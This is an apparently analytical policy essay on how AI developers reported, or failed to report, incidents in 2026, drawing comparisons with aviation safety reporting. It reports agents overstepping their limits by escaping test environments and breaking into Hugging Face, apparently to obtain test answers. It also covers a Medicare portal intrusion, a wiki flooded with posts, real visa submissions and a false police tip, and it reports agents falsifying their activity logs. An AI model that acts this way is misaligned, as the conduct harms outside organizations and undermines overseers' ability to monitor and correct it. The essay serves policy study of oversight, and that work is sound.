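The NTSB announced 50 recommendations in January 2026 in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Several concern what happens to information after it is collected. The NTSB asked the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been in a near collision or set off a TCAS alarm. It asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic branch shares safety data, and it asked the transportation secretary to help set up an independent panel on the branch's safety culture.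 It also asked the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters and to find out why its pilots so rarely file reports.

The NTSB also wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. The FAA could build the database from its own radar records, which don't depend on people's willingness to report their own mistakes. The database therefore need not conflict with the October 2026 order, which keeps more safety information from the public. Army safety officers, helicopter companies and journalists could then look for dangerous places themselves instead of relying on the FAA to notice them.

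## AI incident reports sent to governments that can also punish

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have no equivalent of NASA to report incidents to. When their models took actions in 2026 that nobody had asked for, the developers could tell the public, the organizations affected, or governments with the power to fine or sue them. In some cases, they told nobody until someone else discovered the incident.

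Most of the incidents involved agents, AI models that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Developers test agents in closed environments before release, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off. In several of these tests, the agents reached real computers outside the test environment.

### The incidents and their dates

During an internal test of hacking skills in June and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI came forward on July 21 (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

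In June, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had logged the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed a mailbox that the agency running Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

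Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on July 31 that its models had hacked into three organizations during tests, according to Fortune (2026). It disclosed more incidents in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. The State Department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

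Outsiders revealed some of the other incidents. On September 4, researchers reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had barely changed in ten years. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A week later, other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

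| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Affected organization learned | Government learned | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | June and July | By July 21 | By July 16, from its own monitoring | EU reportedly told before OpenAI's announcement | July 16 and 21 |
| Australian portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Same email | About September 24 |
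| German wiki (OpenAI) | May | Reportedly weeks before September | Unclear | Accounts conflict | September 4 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | By early October | Same notice | Early October |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Same notice | Early October |

### What disclosure brought the companies

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face hack and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate it. This was more than any US law required, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The NTSB also depended on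 the FAA for information when it investigated the Washington collision, but the FAA could not exclude its own conduct from that investigation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI, and members of Congress demanded its records, with little success. In Australia, the late email led to a government taskforce, a rapid review and new momentum for an AI safety law in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) also cites a report that Australia would investigate whether the access had broken the law. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks what AI agents do wrong, relies here on larger news outlets.

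Officials were angry about the delay as well as the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Philadelphia police also complained about how long Anthropic had taken to detect and report the false tip.

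### Why California received no report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold."

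Arnold and Llerena explain why. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has no such requirement but has three conditions of its own:

- the model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior; and
- it showed that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

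When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigators later reported, about two weeks after Snow testified, that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the first condition much easier to satisfy. The second condition is arguably met too, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not expect a real attack. That leaves the third, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to satisfy because the hack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

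The conditions are also circular. The law requires a detailed account of an incident only after someone has decided that it involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe, but a developer or regulator may need that account to decide. Controllers at La Guardia faced a simpler version of this problem when a near miss went unreported because it did not count as an operational error.

The Office of Emergency Services has defended the result, saying the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill of his would have covered the hack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according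 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Who can see and use a state report

SB 53 protects incident reports from the public more than from the authorities. The text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports and reports by employees from public records requests. But the state may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) adds that officials may receive versions with the trade secrets blacked out, and that the state will start publishing its own report about the incidents in 2027.

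The attorney general enforces the law. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, so the fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

These penalties are for staying silent or breaking the law's other requirements, and a company does not reduce them by admitting a violation. The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) does nearly the reverse, since an airline avoids the fine by admitting the violation. A public records exemption also protects a developer much less than the regulation that stops the FAA from using reports made to NASA for enforcement. A company that reports to California must still worry about how the attorney general would use the report in a case under another law.

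New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. But Arnold and Llerena found that the two laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so a hack like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside all three, in which case the shorter deadline would not apply. Even when a report is required, it may contain little more than a date and a short summary.

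The state agencies might also struggle to act on the reports they receive. Arnold and Llerena criticize provisions that restrict states from sharing developers' assessments of their own internal use of AI, and give the example of a warning kept within an Illinois agency. The FAA's experience before the Washington collision suggests that this concern is serious, although the FAA already had both the data and the power to act.

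### The EU receives a report and asks for more

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The same office enforces the rules, and its enforcement powers date from August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

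OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a reposted news article, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard. The official spoke on July 31, the same day Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with the two companies in Foo. If the official was right, both companies reported their incidents before the AI Office had the power to fine them.

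In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said it had sent information requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. The AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Fischer and Presta both describe this as an investigation.

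Once the European Commission sends a company a request for information, the company can no longer choose what to leave out. According to the lawyer Elisabetta Righini, quoted in The Next Web, the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of its model. The AI Act also allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so an American developer has to consider that a report to the Commission could eventually reach the US government.

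It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test into the real world. OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible.

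Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the incident must be reported. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts it outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta point to the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches also count, but only in non-binding guidance.

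The exemption seems hard to justify for an incident like this one. A developer may test its most capable model with the fewest safeguards before release, so a rule that starts at release would not cover a period when a report could be especially useful.

OpenAI seems to have reported less readily after July. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on September 18 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

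News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of a German wiki to the EU. On September 7 The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited the Commission as its source, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both could be partly right if OpenAI filed a report only after the researchers had published theirs. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

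### Washington demands reports, then offers leniency

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behavior by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found only partial duties. For example, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would make companies report behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight.

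President Trump's administration tried to get incident reports without a law. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a nonbinding accord with the White House that committed them to controls and audits. Trump also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in early October, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm.

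Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force warned it would not tolerate companies that gave notice late, did too little to fix a problem or avoided responsibility for it. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other problems. It discussed no new laws or rules. It has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

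The government had other ways to penalize companies. In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. The agency could use an incident report to help show that a company's earlier assurances were false, but a company that hides a known weakness risks the same charge. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the task force that demanded immediate disclosure. He therefore has a role in both seeking disclosure and punishing companies, whereas NASA had no part in punishing the pilots it asked to report candidly.

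Whether a company would be liable for the hacking itself is less clear. The main federal computer crime law requires proof that the access was intentional, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. Prosecutors could still argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct, according to Merken and Scarcella. An internal record of what engineers knew, and when, would be valuable evidence in such a case.

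### A federal definition of a near miss

On October 16, the day after the task force met, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

As Hoefer describes it, the document defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the rules or safeguards meant to confine it to its task or keep people in charge. The event counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked or directed the agent, because the attacker is then the source of the problem. The document also defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident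 but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

This definition is much broader than the state definition. The Hugging Face hack would almost certainly qualify, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too. The developer doesn't have to wait for an injury or decide whether the model was deceptive. The definition would also cover an escape that a developer stops before the agent reaches anyone else's computer, which is the kind of event that state laws don't cover and outsiders are least likely to discover.

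Under the document's practices, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root causes and strengthen their controls before resuming. The document also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. NIST, which does research and writes standards, looks a little like NASA in that it does not punish companies. But the practices are voluntary, so they can't by themselves stop the FTC or the Justice Department from using a report that one of the three agencies shares with them.

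Hoefer thinks the most useful reports will also be the most dangerous to write. An account of what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers already knew would help other developers prevent a similar incident, but it would also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. GovAI, an AI governance research group, has therefore called for ways to encourage early and candid reports, including reports of near misses.

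### The twelve-month advice

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that in November the task force advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Officials reportedly told the agencies that their existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. The FTC had earlier signaled that it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to Emergent, so the advice would be a marked change.

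Emergent, which sells AI software and publishes news on its website, is a weak source for a major change in policy. Its article attributes the advice to an unnamed administration official. It dates the meeting November 14, a Saturday, but later refers to a Thursday meeting, which would have been November 12. Companies would be unwise to rely on the terms until the administration or an agency publishes them.

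Even if the account is accurate, the task force only gave advice, and each agency would decide whether to follow it. Advice to federal agencies also cannot protect a company from California's attorney general, the European Commission, the Australian government or a private lawsuit. Emergent says the policy concerns "cyber liability", which might not cover an agent that files a false police tip without hacking anything.

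The closest aviation precedent is the FAA's 1975 offer to pilots, who distrusted it even though it came with written conditions. AI developers would have even less to rely on. They would know from the start that the offer made to them might end, as the FAA's immunity for reports of near collisions did. They would also need to know whether an agency could act after the offer ended on something they had reported while it was in force.

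### Were the companies afraid to report?

Much of the delay in reporting came from slow detection, which fear of punishment cannot explain because a company cannot withhold an incident it does not know about. In Australia, OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach. It had logged the incident by the 55th day, so about two-thirds of the delay came before it is known to have been aware of the breach. Anthropic took roughly two months to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, then told them within a couple of weeks.

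Narrow definitions explain why California received no report about Hugging Face. OpenAI had no reason to fear the state's Office of Emergency Services, which itself said the company had nothing to report. The same explanation may apply to the RubyGems incident in Europe, if OpenAI sincerely believed it was not serious.

The remaining cases are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew about the Australian breach for at least four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had also known about the German wiki incident for weeks. Google apparently said nothing until a newspaper called. These companies might have feared regulators, and a waiver from regulators would remove only that fear. They might also have feared bad publicity, worried about competitors or wanted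 to finish investigating, which is the reason OpenAI gave for the delay in Australia.

The dates in Europe fit the theory that the threat of punishment reduces candor. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly told the Commission about their hacks before August 2, when it gained the power to fine them. After that date, OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. But this compares a serious hack with an episode whose seriousness OpenAI disputes, so the difference between the incidents may alone explain why OpenAI filed no formal report.

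Other evidence suggests that the threat of punishment can encourage disclosure. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip soon after Australia had rebuked OpenAI for being late. OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models in mid-September, less than two weeks after researchers exposed the wiki incident, and revealed further cases at the same time. Both companies may have concluded that getting caught hiding an incident would harm them more than admitting it. Mills and colleagues similarly argued that airlines disclose violations partly because they expect the FAA to punish the ones it discovers itself.

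OpenAI's request for a tougher California law also seems odd for a company that simply fears reporting. Arnold and Llerena give a reason that could explain it. While reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A company that expects to disclose anyway would benefit if its competitors had to do so too.

All of this evidence is limited because the known incidents mostly involved someone outside the company. Hugging Face could inspect its own servers, researchers could read the wiki's edit history, and the Philadelphia police had the tip. An outsider can't see an agent that tries to escape from a test and fails. The chance of getting caught after staying silent (*p* in the earlier discussion of pilots) is therefore high for many of the incidents that became public and close to zero for near misses inside a laboratory. Fear of punishment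 would most affect the reporting of those near misses, and the public record contains almost nothing about them.

A regulator could find out more by comparing what developers know with what they report. OpenAI's retrospective review must have produced a list of the runs in which its agents broke the rules. The AI Office could ask for that list, count the events that meet the new federal definition of a near miss, and see how many OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. If the company had disclosed most of the embarrassing events as well as the harmless ones, fear would be a poor explanation for its delays. But developers who expect such a request have a reason to look less carefully for rule-breaking.

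## Proposals for a confidential channel for AI developers' reports

According to Fischer and Presta, companies were still deciding for themselves at the end of November 2026 how, when and what to report after an AI agent misbehaved. Several groups have proposed a confidential channel that would lead companies to report more. Of these proposals, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) borrows most openly from aviation.

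### What SAFE would ask of its members

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft of SAFE for comment on August 4, 2026. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the drafters. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched the week before. Hugging Face had direct experience of the problem because OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers that summer.

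Members would report any incident in which an AI system gets into someone else's computers without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. The deadlines below come from Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member must do |
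|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organizations affected (within 72 hours for customers whose data may be exposed) |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

OpenAI had logged its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal by August 12 and told Australia by email on September 10. If SAFE had been operating with OpenAI as a member, and its deadlines had run from August 12, SAFE would have had a first report by August 18. The public report would have been due on September 11, the day after the email.

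Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and a company that thought its agent was in a simulation would still have to report the event. This avoids the circular test in California's law, which can depend on whether the model was deceptive.

Members would also have to preserve evidence. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, logs, software versions, credentials, records of who approved what, and a complete timeline. Reviewers would ask whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a safeguard the developer was relying on. They might recommend that test computers block outgoing connections by default, or that an agent stop automatically when its permissions are unclear.

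SAFE itself would hold the reports. Under the draft, it would be governed independently, with no single company or part of the industry in control, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers."

SAFE offers no safe harbor, and an industry group could not create one because it cannot bind the FTC, a state attorney general or a court. Within four business days, a member would have written an account of its own failure and stored the evidence. A plaintiff could ask a judge to order the release of both, as the victims' lawyers did with Comair's safety reports. The alliance is counting on companies to join anyway, since security teams already share information about threats. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback." But security teams mostly share what attackers have done to them, and the alliance would also ask them to share what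 their own systems did to others.

Analysts in NASA's system have only what the reporter tells them, and they don't investigate incidents. Another Nvidia manager, Justin Boitano, misdescribed the system when he told Axios that SAFE followed it and that its experts can investigate incidents using an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE looks more like a mixture of two other programs. The preserved logs resemble Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), in which airlines study data recorded on ordinary flights. A company that reports its own failure by a deadline resembles an airline in the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP), except that the airline gets leniency in return.

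### Who has joined

SAFE was still a proposal when the Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation's governance on September 2. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed SAFE as the current request for comments at the time.

The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft, including Visa and BlackRock. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Agents from those three companies caused the best-known incidents of 2026. Without the companies' participation, reports to SAFE about such incidents would have to come mainly from the victims.

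The three companies do have an older information-sharing agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute (2025) says it covers exploitable flaws, attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. None of these clearly covers an agent that leaves a test and breaks into another company's systems, and it is unclear how much the members use the agreement.

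The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that information sharing and incident reporting serve different purposes and need different designs. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, defines information sharing as a continuing exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as formal notice to a government body. By those definitions, SAFE is information sharing with the deadlines of incident reporting. This combination is awkward because the deadlines will make companies cautious and no government enforces them.

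### The missing public body

Gabriel Accascina, whose misheard clearance led to a report to NASA, thinks the comparison with aviation is sound but that SAFE leaves out its most important part, a public institution with no commercial interest in the result. Accascina's CircleID essay points out that no international public institution appears in the draft. Whoever runs SAFE will decide what counts as an incident and which lessons to share. Accascina compares this with the management of internet names, which the US government steered toward private management in 1998 and which took almost twenty years to gain international legitimacy.

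Accascina wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, but does not want governments to run SAFE or read its reports. SAFE would keep the reports confidential but publish lessons by default. The Washington collision supports publishing the lessons, since the Army could not see the airlines' pooled data in ASIAS.

In a comment on the essay, Justin Philip Flores wrote that pilots report to NASA because doing so gives them limited immunity. Flores thought lawmakers and voters would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same, especially after a summer of escaped agents. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without anyone's report, while an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteered. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

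The political objection is weaker than it looked in August. If Emergent's account is right, the White House task force has since advised agencies to treat companies that report more leniently. Since 1990, the FAA has also forgiven airlines that report a violation, stop it and fix its cause. Lawmakers might accept such conditional leniency more readily than simple immunity. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pairs protection from liability with possible penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

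Others have proposed the public body that SAFE lacks. The Federation of American Scientists suggested a voluntary federal hub that takes NASA's system as one of its models. Under a proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, companies would have to report deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but could report near misses voluntarily. Public ownership alone would not protect reporters as well as NASA's system does, because pilots also rely on a regulation that keeps their reports out of FAA enforcement cases.

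### GovAI's plan to change the reporting laws

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, would build on the mandatory systems in Europe and the American states. It makes seven recommendations:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- have independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
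- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbors that reward early and candid reports; and
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

A safe harbor for AI developers would serve a different purpose from NASA's, which encourages people to report at all. A company that obeys a reporting law must report, but it can still choose how much to say and how soon. Protection could reward companies for giving a full account on the third day instead of a thin one on the fifteenth. A trial makes sense because nobody knows how much leniency it would take to get candid reports. Companies would need to know beforehand whether the protection would continue after the trial ends.

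Independent investigations could make companies less candid, because people suing them could use the published findings. Congress eased this problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though courts admit its investigators' factual reports. AI investigators would probably need a similar rule. The alternative is voluntary investigations, like the one OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face hack. GovAI says that such investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

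### What nine industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems and use them to hold companies accountable. Agencies without regulatory power generally run systems meant for learning. Few systems attempt both, because accountability and learning tend to require opposite designs.

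Wei and Heim give another reason to use an agency that can't punish people, besides the fact that people trust it. A regulator may not want many reports, because they can make it look as if it has failed. A former specialist at the Reagan National tower recalled managers who thought reports made the tower "look bad."

Requiring companies to report to regulators may also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some of the laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. If AI developers behave in the same way, the narrow definitions in the state AI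 laws will lead to more harm as well as missing reports.

Wei and Heim are unsure whether NASA's system suits AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and harms from AI can appear in almost any industry. Unions helped make the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) work, but AI companies have virtually none. Close cooperation could also let companies capture their regulator.

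Their claim that NASA's model "has not succeeded elsewhere" goes too far. They base it on the rail version, which only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined, but Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan have all set up confidential systems for aviation, and derailments fell at one of the railroad trial sites. The rail version struggled mainly because each company had to agree to take part, whereas a pilot could write to NASA without asking an airline. This is still a bad sign for SAFE, which also needs companies to sign up.

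### The European alternative: a duty to report, with protection

European aviation law makes reporting compulsory and protects the person who reports. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, mechanics, designers and others must report events on an official list within 72 hours. They usually report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone in aviation can report other hazards voluntarily. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and, normally, its final analysis within three months. These two deadlines are close to SAFE's later ones.

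The protection limits how governments and employers may use a report. Governments must not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law can override this. Employers must not punish staff because of a report. Neither protection covers willful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Employees who think their employer has broken the rules can complain to a body designated by their country.

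Each country also chooses whether its aviation regulator, its accident investigators or another independent body receives the reports, so a report may well go to the authority that issues licenses. American pilots in 1975 would have objected strongly to this, but they had only an FAA policy to rely on, whereas Europe has written the promise into law.

A similar AI law could avoid Flores's objection by requiring developers to report, fining them for failing to do so, and reserving personal protection for engineers whose honest mistakes the reports describe. The law would then forgive employees more than companies. Deciding which events must be reported would be the hard part. Europe's aviation list is long and detailed because it draws on decades of incidents, while US agencies published their first definition of an AI "control incident" only in October.

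### Evaluation results are not confessions

Governments also receive evidence that doesn't involve a failure, such as evaluation results. An evaluation is a planned measurement, for example of how many hacking tasks a model can complete. The developer knows in advance that there will be a result, and reporting a high score does not mean admitting a mistake. Fear of admitting mistakes therefore matters less than who chooses the tests and how thoroughly the model is tested.

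Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models itself, sometimes before release. It is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Both bodies give developers feedback and publish some of their findings. Developers mainly give them models to test and the technical information they need to do so.

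Some companies now want governments to play a larger role in testing AI models. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions for such evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's ability to finish evaluations on time.

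Aviation's nearest equivalent is certification, in which a manufacturer gives the FAA test results before an aircraft may carry passengers. The FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft, but it can also miss something the manufacturer understood better, as it did with the 737 MAX's software.

Freedom-of-information laws in both countries exempt trade secrets and confidential business information, so a competitor or journalist would struggle to get developers' information, but the exemptions do not stop government bodies from sharing it with each other. Neither institute has a published rule like the one that keeps NASA reports out of FAA enforcement cases. The 2024 American announcement did not specify whether the institute could pass information to the FTC or the Justice Department, and the Commerce Department has since told CAISI to work with defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies.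 Unless its own agreement forbids it, a developer should assume that an enforcer could see the results. The EU has little separation between the two roles, because the AI Office can ask for developers' evaluation results and also enforces the law.

Evaluations are harder to separate from incidents when a test goes wrong. OpenAI was measuring hacking skills when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the same logs recorded both the measurement and the intrusion. If a government institute had run that test, it would have held the evidence before anyone decided whether to report an incident. Testing agreements should specify in advance whom the institute would tell and how quickly. GovAI says that government evaluators have already revealed some of the recent incidents.

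### How well the aviation comparison fits

Most of these proposals expect reports from companies, which worry about lawsuits, competitors and their reputations, while a pilot who reports to NASA worries about losing a license or a job. VDRP is therefore a better guide than NASA's program to how companies will behave, and the Southwest case shows how a company can use disclosure to gain time.

Removing names also protects AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier labs. A reader with no other clues has about a one-in-five chance of guessing which lab sent a report, or one in two if the report mentions a method that only two labs use. NASA once agreed to leave out the make and model of aircraft, but an AI report without comparable details might teach other developers very little.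 ASAP is a more useful model here. Its committee can often work out who was flying, so the program protects pilots mainly by limiting what the airline and the FAA may do with the report.

A waiver is also useful only if there is a penalty to waive. Pilots know they can lose their licenses for entering controlled airspace without permission. Few laws specify how a developer must contain an agent during a test, so a developer cannot tell what a waiver would be worth. It has more reason to fear that someone will use its report in a case under a general law, such as the ban on misleading consumers. The FAA's rule on FOQA data fits this situation better than NASA's waiver because it limits how the FAA may use the data, whatever the penalty. In return, the airline must have a procedure for correcting the dangers it finds.

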